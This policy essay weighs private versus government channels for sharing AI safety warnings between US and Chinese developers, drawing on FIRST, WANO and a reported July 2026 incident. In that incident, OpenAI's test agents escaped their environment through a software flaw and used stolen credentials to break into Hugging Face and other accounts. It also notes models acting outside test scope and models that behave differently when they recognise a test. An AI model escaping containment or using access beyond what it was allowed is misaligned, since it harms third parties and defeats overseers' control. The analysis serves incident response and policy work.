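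The evidence suggests that FIRST suspended Huawei because of American law, not rivalry, although two of Huawei's competitors, Cisco and Juniper, were on its board. FIRST said publicly that it regretted the decision, and its executive director, Chris Gibson, said that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part. The Chinese company Alibaba remained a member. In its annual report, FIRST (2020) complained that export restrictions and sanctions had forced it to suspend "teams in good standing". FIRST is a non-profit incorporated in North Carolina, so it had little choice but to follow American law as its lawyers read it.

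FIRST had no clear guidance on what the law required. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2019) attributed the suspension to uncertainty about whether the information members shared was a restricted technology export. The American engineering association IEEE had a similar problem but solved it quickly. On 22 May 2019, it issued a statement restricting Huawei employees' participation in its activities, including reviewing papers for its journals. It had replaced that statement by 2 June (IEEE, 2019). According to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*, Chinese scientists had protested strongly, and the US government had confirmed that export controls didn't apply to IEEE's publishing.

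IEEE's journals were easier to exempt because their contents become public. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove (2019) warned that organisations developing technical standards with Huawei did nearly all their work in members-only settings before publishing the results. FIRST was in an even worse position because it never intends to publish much of what its members share.

### Later rules and Huawei's status

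On 18 June 2020, the US Department of Commerce changed Huawei's entry on the list and withdrew an advisory opinion from August 2019. American companies could now give Huawei lightly controlled technology without a licence, but only to help develop a standard in a standards organisation (DLA Piper, *US Department of Commerce clears Huawei to participate in international standards organizations*, 2020). Officials later extended the exception to other listed companies. FIRST maintains standards, such as a system for scoring how severe a flaw is, so Huawei might have been able to return to that part of its work, but the exception doesn't cover discussion of live attacks.

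Export rules for cybersecurity tools that took effect in March 2022 broadly permit companies to disclose vulnerabilities and respond to incidents, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. These rules probably don't help much with companies on the Entity List. Those companies face additional licence requirements and can't benefit from most licence exceptions, according to BIS's *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List*.

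It is unclear whether FIRST has readmitted Huawei. Trusted Introducer, a European directory of security teams, lists Huawei as a non-member of FIRST since 2 September 2019. The entry was last changed in August 2026, but that line may not have been updated then. Ransomware.live's *8 CSIRTs / CERTs in China* (2026), a list from March, did not cite FIRST as the source for its Huawei entry, but the site's July list, *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China* (2026), did. FIRST may have readmitted Huawei between those dates, but neither organization seems to have announced it. If Huawei is still suspended, the "temporary" suspension has lasted more than seven years.

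Both lists also show the teams of Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese camera makers that Commerce put on the Entity List in October 2019, as members of FIRST. If the lists are right, a company on the Entity List can belong to FIRST after all, and either the lawyers' reading of the rules or FIRST's way of limiting what such members receive has changed. That would be encouraging for Zhipu, which is also on the Entity List.

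In the meantime, a team from the United Arab Emirates sponsored Huawei to join a network of response teams from Islamic countries, as Security MEA's *Huawei becomes the first global ICT play to officially join the OIC-CERT* reports. Excluding a company may move its exchanges to places where American companies learn less, rather than end them.

### Which conditions AI developers share

AI developers fear a common disaster less than nuclear operators do. An AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident, particularly a foreign rival's, whereas a German utility could not gain any from an accident in Ukraine. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders turned to a Chinese model, which was good publicity for Chinese AI. In the invented example, an accident abroad gives the plant's owner a 10% chance of losing $2 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. If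 the owner also expected the accident to bring it more than $200 million in new profits, it would have no selfish reason to help prevent the accident. A very large disaster would probably be bad for every developer, since governments might restrict them all.

Nuclear operators also had little rivalry to overcome. They mostly sell electricity in their own regions, so a plant in Hungary can't take business from one in Japan, whereas AI developers sell to many of the same customers. FIRST's members show that competitors can still exchange information if it is mainly about outside attackers. That describes lists of criminals who misuse chatbots fairly well, but not results on what a new model can do.

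WANO's history has no real equivalent to American companies' accusations of distillation, because nobody can build a reactor by studying the electricity it produces. Nuclear operators could let a foreign team walk through the control room without fearing that the visitors would be able to copy the reactor. An AI developer would be very unlikely to let a competitor's engineers watch it train a model, but it could more safely let them watch an emergency drill. Visitors to Zhipu, for example, could check the emergency preparations it has described without seeing the model's weights.

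Safety information can also go out of date much faster in AI than in nuclear power. A lesson about a valve can remain useful for as long as the reactor runs, often 40 years or more, while a jailbreak may matter for only a few weeks before the developer replaces the model. AI companies would therefore need something closer to FIRST's direct contacts than to a carefully written WANO report. They would also need FIRST's handling rules, since a working jailbreak is far more useful to an attacker than a report of a stuck valve.

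WANO set up regional centres on both sides of the political divide, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a coordinating centre in London. It kept its Moscow centre after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and occupied a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and it has been setting up another centre in Shanghai. FIRST suspended a team from the Russian security company Kaspersky within about a month of the invasion. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) called this a blow to trust between experts. The location of the secretariat can't fully explain the difference. Operators in Russia and Ukraine run similar reactors, so excluding the Russians would have cut off useful experience. Some FIRST members, however, may have feared sharing information about attacks with a company from the country they suspected of carrying them out. American developers might have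 the same fear about sharing information on hacking with Chinese companies.

Like FIRST, the Frontier Model Forum is an American organisation, but its board consists entirely of its members. A new secretariat in Singapore or Geneva might seem more neutral to Alibaba, but American export law would still apply to technology that OpenAI sent to Zhipu through the secretariat.

Both cases therefore required official consent. The Soviet state owned its nuclear plants, so their operators could hardly have joined WANO without the government's approval. The US and Chinese governments both tolerated FIRST, whose members include China's national response team and the American cybersecurity agency CISA. But tolerance wasn't enough once Huawei was on the Entity List, because FIRST needed to know what its members could lawfully send. IEEE changed course only 11 days after its first statement because officials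 gave it a clear answer. If the Commerce Department said in writing whether a jailbreak counts as controlled technology, that could help exchange between AI developers more than a new organisation would.

Google, Alibaba and Tencent's cloud business already have teams in FIRST. Alibaba isn't known to be on the Entity List, so Google's team could probably send Alibaba's team a warning, marked red, about criminals who use both companies' models to write ransomware. Alibaba's security staff would then have to pass the warning on to the people who build Qwen, but they couldn't do that under a red marking unless Google had named those people as recipients.

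## Whether exchange between companies could replace a government channel

How far exchange between companies could replace a government channel depends on the channel's purpose. For example, Google's security team could help Alibaba stop a ransomware gang, but it couldn't assure a Chinese general that the US government had not ordered an attack.

### Six jobs for a channel

| Job | Companies | Governments |
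|---|---|---|
| Warn quickly | good, if engineers know whom to call and their lawyers agree | slower, because the warning passes through two governments |
| Carry technical detail | good | poor, unless a developer writes the message |
| Vouch for the message | good for claims the recipient can test, poor for others | good for a government's own orders, poor for a company's model |
| Compel action | none | good at home, none abroad |
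| Handle secrets | fair for trade secrets, but export law gets in the way | can authorise a disclosure, but may exploit what they receive |
| Calm a crisis | poor | good, if the other side believes them |

Practical requirements reduce the companies' speed advantage over a government channel. An engineer at OpenAI who found a flaw could write to one at Moonshot within minutes, but would first need a contact there, a secure connection and a lawyer's approval. Legal approval alone might take longer than sending the warning through a government.

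An example with invented numbers shows why using both routes could make sense. Suppose that each of the official route's three steps works 80% of the time. A warning then arrives in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of cases. A direct message has only one step, approval by the lawyers, but suppose that they approve it just 30% of the time. If OpenAI tries both routes, at least one warning arrives in 1 − (0.49 × 0.7), or about 66%, of cases. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the two routes fail independently, and a dispute between Washington and Beijing could close both at once.

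To vouch for a message, the sender has to show that it is genuine and true. A digital signature can show that a message came from OpenAI, but whether Moonshot can tell that it is true depends on the claim. Moonshot can test a jailbreak in five minutes, so it doesn't need to trust OpenAI. If OpenAI instead warned that a certain training method teaches models to deceive their testers, Moonshot would have to trust OpenAI or spend months repeating the work. The US government can speak with authority about what American forces are doing, but it would have to ask OpenAI about OpenAI's agents.

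Only the Chinese government can compel a Chinese developer to fix a dangerous flaw in its model. If Moonshot refused to fix one in Kimi, OpenAI and the US government could only complain. That is reason enough to have an official channel, even if every message on it arrives a day late.

### The positions on substitution

In January 2025, when official talks had lapsed, Singer argued that US and Chinese companies could provide "temporary scaffolding" until their governments built something permanent. He meant shared rules, such as published safety frameworks, more than a way of passing on warnings, and he didn't think voluntary commitments could replace regulation. His idea was reasonable at the time, but the companies did very little of what he proposed. The Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments still haven't published frameworks, and the governments agreed on an incident channel before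 the companies had set up their own.

Most speakers at the UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, which France had called to discuss AI and international security, wanted governments to take the lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the council that no leader, company or nation could manage the problem alone. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

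Starting with the alert, as Bessent's proposal to Beijing did, seems more practical than Amodei's order. An alert is much easier because a government can warn others about an escaped agent without letting anyone inspect its laboratories. Verifying a ban on AI-designed weapons would be very hard, since a model that helps to design vaccines has many of the skills needed to design weapons.

OpenAI can act on Altman's promise to slow down by delaying its own model, but it can't bind Moonshot to do the same. A private agreement between the two companies to delay together would raise antitrust problems in both the US and China.

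The governments at the meeting disagreed about what to do, but they mostly assumed that governments should be the ones to act. According to Xinhua, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to take place between governments. That position would rule out a company channel as a substitute, though Russia has no authority over what OpenAI and Alibaba tell each other.

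Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution prefers an official track for a more practical reason. He argues that talks need approval from China's top leaders before much else can happen, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. His point weakens the claim that only governments can verify. Governments could in principle demand inspections that no company could, but neither government has yet agreed to inspections or knows quite what inspectors would measure.

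OpenAI doesn't seem to see official talks as competing with its own efforts. One of its executives was "cautiously optimistic" about the US working with China on AI and considered communication a starting place (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, speaking for companies that use AI without training the most powerful models, told the council that the bigger risk was a few companies and countries controlling the technology. A channel between leading developers could also miss companies like his. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so a warning shared only among the Forum's members would not have reached it.

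### Suspicion that safety means containment

Chinese officials have a particular reason to doubt warnings from American companies. In an essay published that September, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. According to ABC News, he also wrote that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

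Similar fears had surfaced before the essay. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). In July, Xi had called for keeping AI under human control and, in the same remarks, objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

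These fears have some basis, because Amodei openly wants Chinese developers to be both safer and slower. The two aims are compatible, but a Chinese company can't easily tell which one motivates a particular warning. Suppose that a week before Moonshot releases a new Kimi model, Anthropic privately warns that an early version can help a novice make a pathogen. Moonshot can check the claim if Anthropic includes the test, but Anthropic may consider the test too dangerous to send. Moonshot then has only the word of a competitor that would benefit from a delay. Suspicion is therefore most harmful when the warning is most serious, because those warnings are the hardest to prove safely.

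Beijing probably would not trust Washington more than it trusts Anthropic in general, since Washington imposes the chip restrictions. But the notices that Bessent described in November would be about the sender's own incidents. If Washington admits that an American company's agents have escaped, Beijing can hardly interpret the admission as a plot to hold China back.

Chinese experts and officials also don't dispute that the risks are real. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, and that concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. The main obstacle is how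 Chinese officials think Americans will use safety talks.

### How official a Chinese company's channel would be

Some people doubt that a channel between companies would be private. As Singer noted, Chinese industry has more explicit ties to the government than Western industry. The think tank that runs the Chinese safety commitments belongs to a ministry, and Zhipu has said it tells a regulator when a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. An American developer that writes to Zhipu should assume that officials may read the message.

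Contact between companies could be useful in an emergency. If OpenAI's agents were out of control in a Chinese hospital network, OpenAI would want the Chinese government to know quickly, and a call to Zhipu or Alibaba might get the news to a Chinese ministry before the US Treasury found the right official to contact.

The reply is partly right. News would probably travel from a Chinese developer to the industry ministry, which has engineers who can understand it. It is much less certain to reach the trade officials who negotiated the incident channel, or the armed forces if they were deciding how to respond. The message would also carry no government authority, so OpenAI can say that its agents escaped by accident, but it can't say on behalf of the United States that no American agency was involved. And if the message contains a working jailbreak, the developer's ties to the ministry may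 also bring it to people who want to use it.

American developers are not fully independent of their government either. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), the Trump administration reviews models before release under a scheme that is voluntary in name only, so Zhipu might reasonably suspect that whatever it tells OpenAI will reach the US government.

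A bigger difficulty is that a company channel, like WANO and FIRST, would need official consent. Companies would find it hardest to get permission when official talks have broken down, which is when a substitute would be most useful.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Thorbecke notes that Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen unofficial dialogues on AI safety since 2023, a period that includes more than two years without official talks, so Beijing evidently let Chinese experts keep meeting foreigners. But these were discussions among experts and officials attending in a private capacity, which a government can easily tolerate. Beijing would probably apply more scrutiny to an arrangement in which DeepSeek sends details of unpublished flaws to US developers.

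### A failure that models in both countries share

In the summer of 2026, US and Chinese developers found that they had the same problem with safety tests. The German Marshall Fund lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot that acted outside the tests' intended scope. All four companies need test environments that can contain a capable agent, and each now knows something about how such environments fail.

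The best case for exchange between companies is sharing information about incidents. OpenAI could tell Moonshot which of its alarms went off and which did not, and Moonshot could describe what Kimi K3 did and how its staff noticed. Neither account would help the other company copy a model. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also thinks that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding limits on either country. According to China Daily, his examples were how to evaluate the risk of losing control, how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build enclosures that actually constrain them.

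Trade officials could add little to such a conversation, but their governments might have to act on its results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". A developer with fewer chips and a competitor close behind might learn about the same controls and decide not to adopt them because they would slow its research. If that developer was Chinese, OpenAI could do nothing about the decision, but the Chinese government could make the controls compulsory.

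A flaw can also lie in software that many developers buy from the same vendor. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. OpenAI reported this flaw to the vendor, along with others that its models found during its review. A Chinese developer that uses the same product and installs the vendor's updates gets the fix without any contact with OpenAI. For ordinary software, the vendor already does much of what a cross-border channel would do.

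The vendor of a language model can't fix other companies' models. If the water-treatment jailbreak were discovered, OpenAI and Zhipu would each have to repair their own model. The US government could help most by allowing OpenAI to email Zhipu the details, and wouldn't need to relay them itself.

### Who knew what in the Hugging Face case

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of how fast companies can establish the facts, because Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published accounts of it. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from OpenAI's statement and later technical report.

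| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | announces that it detected and stopped an AI-driven intrusion earlier that week; has told the police; doesn't know whose model did it | doesn't know that its models were involved |
| 17 | hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | still doesn't know the source | gets an alert about odd behaviour in one of its own tests; sees no link to Hugging Face |
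| 20 | confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials; reports that an OpenAI address appears in its own investigation | finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left; contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 | continues to investigate with OpenAI | announces that its models were responsible |

On 17 July, OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI had not yet connected its tests with the intrusion, and nothing suggests that it was pretending. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true but incomplete. According to the later report, the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and OpenAI at first thought the alert was about something else.

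Once OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence, they needed only a day to combine it. Hugging Face could recognise the stolen credentials that OpenAI had, and OpenAI could recognise an unfamiliar address in Hugging Face's logs. An official who knew neither company's systems could have relayed these details, but would have slowed the exchange.

Delangue later wondered publicly what would have happened if his company had kept quiet about the break-in, according to Thorbecke. OpenAI would probably still have found the credentials on 20 July and called, but the public would have depended on the two companies to admit the break-in. The disclosure also warned other platforms several days before anyone knew the cause.

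In a further update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services during the incident. It said it was notifying the owners directly and had shut down the unreleased research model involved. The next day it announced that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. The companies handled most of this without a government intermediary, although Hugging Face had reported the crime and both companies worked under the same legal system.

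In Hugging Face's own account, the Chinese model analysed evidence of the attack, which is a narrower role than some retellings give it. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, identifies the model as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and the headline credits it with containing the attack. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to sort through and first tried leading models over the internet. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems, and did in hours what would usually take days.

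Zhipu had helped only by publishing the model's weights weeks or months earlier. Neither company's account describes any contact with Zhipu, and Hugging Face needed none. This transfer from a Chinese developer to an American company was very useful, but it provided a tool rather than a warning. It also didn't depend on goodwill, since an attacker could have downloaded the same model. Hugging Face was careful not to treat the episode as an argument against safeguards. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. A Chinese platform probably couldn't join, because OpenAI restricts access to its models in China.

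Suppose the agents had broken into a similar platform run by Alibaba. OpenAI would not have called on 17 July as a customer. Chinese investigators would have found an OpenAI address in their logs and might well have suspected an American operation. If Beijing had asked Washington about it over an incident channel on 16 July, American officials could have honestly said they knew nothing about it, because OpenAI didn't know either. Four days later they would have had to correct themselves, and Beijing might not have believed the correction.

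Washington could have responded better to Beijing's question by sending the suspicious address to American developers and asking them to check their tests. OpenAI might then have found its agents before the alert of 19 July. The answer would have come from the company, after the governments had provided the urgency and the authority to ask for it.

### An attack that one government blames on the other

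The hardest case for a company channel is an attack that one government suspects the other of ordering. Suppose a swarm of AI agents shuts down part of the American electricity grid. Investigators find traces of GLM, and US officials think there is a 40% chance that Beijing directed it.

Zhipu can deny involvement and Beijing can deny giving any order, but these denials are weak evidence because a guilty government would make them too. If the agents used GLM through Zhipu's own servers, Zhipu may have logs showing who opened the accounts, which would be stronger evidence. Suppose an innocent Beijing could produce convincing logs in 80% of such cases, and a guilty one could fake them in 20%.

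In a hypothetical set of 100 cases like this one, Beijing is guilty in 40. It produces logs in 8 of those 40 cases and in 48 of the 60 in which it is innocent. If logs arrive, the chance that Beijing is guilty falls from 40% to 8/56, or about 14%. If Beijing promises logs and none arrive, the chance rises to 32/44, or about 73%. A crisis channel is therefore more useful if it can carry evidence that the other side can check. But even an innocent government might hesitate to promise logs, because it would look guilty if it failed to produce them.

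The company holds that evidence but would be poorly placed to pass it on. Zhipu would need Beijing's permission to give its logs to the FBI, and Washington probably wouldn't accept them on the word of a company on the Entity List. Even if Zhipu persuaded OpenAI's engineers that the attack came from a criminal gang, OpenAI couldn't order American forces to wait. Beijing could authorise the disclosure, promise to arrest the gang and tell Washington that Chinese forces were not preparing to follow up the attack.

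Open-weight models make the problem worse. If the attackers had downloaded GLM and run it on rented computers, Zhipu would have no logs. Similarly, on 16 July Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an open one. Traces of a Chinese model are therefore weak evidence of a Chinese attacker. Zhipu's engineers could explain this to American investigators better than a diplomat could, and that might be their most useful contribution, but officials would still have to decide whether to believe them.

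### Contact between American and Chinese developers

The best-known examples of safety information passing between the two countries are all indirect, such as Anthropic's published tests of GLM-5.3, the Chinese paper on OpenAI's vocabulary and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2. Zhipu's flaw reports seem to have reached American software makers, but the known reports concern conventional software. In none of these cases did a developer in one country privately tell a developer in the other about a flaw in an AI model.

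US and Chinese developers may still have warned each other privately. A company has little reason to announce that it has warned a foreign competitor, especially if the warning was about its own product or its lawyers were nervous. Engineers also move between companies and meet at conferences. It is therefore hard to say how rare private warnings are, but they are not part of any public arrangement like the one between the Forum's members.

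The Security Council meeting in September could have brought the companies together in public. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), published on the day of the meeting, cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the council alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. But the four invited speakers named in Xinhua's account were Altman, Amodei, Delangue and the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. None came from a Chinese company. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) likewise refers to executives from three companies. It is unclear whether the Chinese developers declined, failed to get permission or took part in some other way. Speaking at the meeting would have shown that Beijing was willing to let DeepSeek and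 Moonshot discuss these risks beside their American competitors, though a short speech would not have amounted to a safety exchange.

### A neutral intermediary

Companies could avoid direct contact by going through an organisation that neither side controls. A developer would report a flaw to it, and its staff would test whether the flaw worked on other companies' models. They would then warn each affected developer without saying who had found it. Moonshot would no longer have to wonder whether a warning from Anthropic was meant to delay Moonshot's launch, because it wouldn't know that the warning came from Anthropic, and the intermediary would already have confirmed that the flaw was real.

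An intermediary could also help to find out whose agents had attacked whom. The Hugging Face case depended on a few matching details, such as stolen credentials and an account that appeared in both investigations. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies find out which items appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Alibaba and OpenAI could use it to compare suspicious accounts. The method doesn't help if one of them leaves items off its list or hasn't yet noticed them, as OpenAI hadn't on 17 July.

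A body that collects working jailbreaks for every major model would be a prime target for both countries' spies, and American export law would still apply to whatever OpenAI sent it. Finding a host that both sides consider neutral would also be hard. In July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, but Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy has joined. Washington is unlikely to let OpenAI report its models' flaws there. The UN might seem more neutral, but Trump told its General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

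A smaller intermediary would be easier to defend. It could keep a list of security contacts at each developer and verify callers' identities, without holding any jailbreaks. That would have been of some use on 20 July if OpenAI had found an Alibaba password among its agents' files and had not known whom to call.

### A narrow agreement on flaws and remedies

American and Chinese developers could also agree directly to exchange a few kinds of information. A workable agreement would probably cover flaws in the recipient's model and ways to fix them, but not training methods or unreleased capabilities. The recipient would promise to use a report only to fix the problem, as the Forum's members do, and the sender could fix its own model before sending the report. Every claim would come with a test the recipient could run, so neither side would have to trust the other's motives.

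Chan suggests a similar approach, "selective sharing", for the two governments. They would first share limited information about incidents that worry them, including ones already public, and share more later. Companies could borrow the idea. OpenAI has published a long technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Its engineers could review the published facts with Moonshot's engineers and ask whether Moonshot's alarms would have caught the same behaviour. Moonshot could do the same with whatever it has published about Kimi K3. American export rules exempt published information, so this would be a fairly safe place to start, as long as the engineers didn't give unpublished technical advice.

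Chinese developers might struggle to contribute at first. According to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites, only five of China's ten leading foundation model developers had reported any safety test results alongside a release in the past year. Developers that don't test for a danger have no results to share, so an agreement that required each member to run a few common tests would be more useful than one that only allowed them to talk, though it would be harder to reach.

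A voluntary agreement between companies would not cover an emergency in which the recipient has to act against its own interest. Moonshot, for example, could receive an accurate report from OpenAI and still release the model.

### Company reports that feed the official channel

The most promising design combines a government channel with direct exchange between companies. A developer that discovers a serious incident would tell its own government, which would alert the other government. The developer would write the technical part of the alert so that trade officials would not have to summarise computer logs. The two governments would then authorise engineers at the affected companies to discuss only that incident directly with each other for a limited time, perhaps a week.

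Under this arrangement, if OpenAI's agents broke into Alibaba, the US government, which can answer for its own forces, would tell the Chinese government that the agents belonged to an American company and were not acting on US government orders. OpenAI, which would have the logs, would give Alibaba the account names and addresses it needed to shut the agents out. If the Chinese company were on the Entity List, as Zhipu is, the US Commerce Department would have to authorize sharing this information in advance, as it once did for security warnings to Huawei.

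Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by ABC News, thinks a formal agreement between the two countries may be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi need only create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both. Political space is the main thing the companies lack. A one-sentence statement from each government permitting calls between named security teams during an incident would require very little of either, and could be more useful to OpenAI and Alibaba than a long statement of principles.

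The design still depends on companies to report their own failures. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after it found the connection, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and was about to learn the source. A developer whose agents had damaged a foreign network without anyone noticing would be under less pressure to report it, and might keep quiet if it feared punishment. The governments could make this less likely by promising not to punish a company for a prompt and honest report, while keeping the right to punish concealment. They would also have to specify which incidents should be reported, and had not done so by early December.

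Smaller flaws should probably stay out of the official channel. If every new jailbreak set off an alert between Washington and Beijing, officials would soon stop reading the alerts. Companies could share information about these flaws directly where the law allows, and use the official channel when an AI agent has escaped into the other country, when a developer refuses to act on a grave warning, or when military officials are asking who caused an incident.
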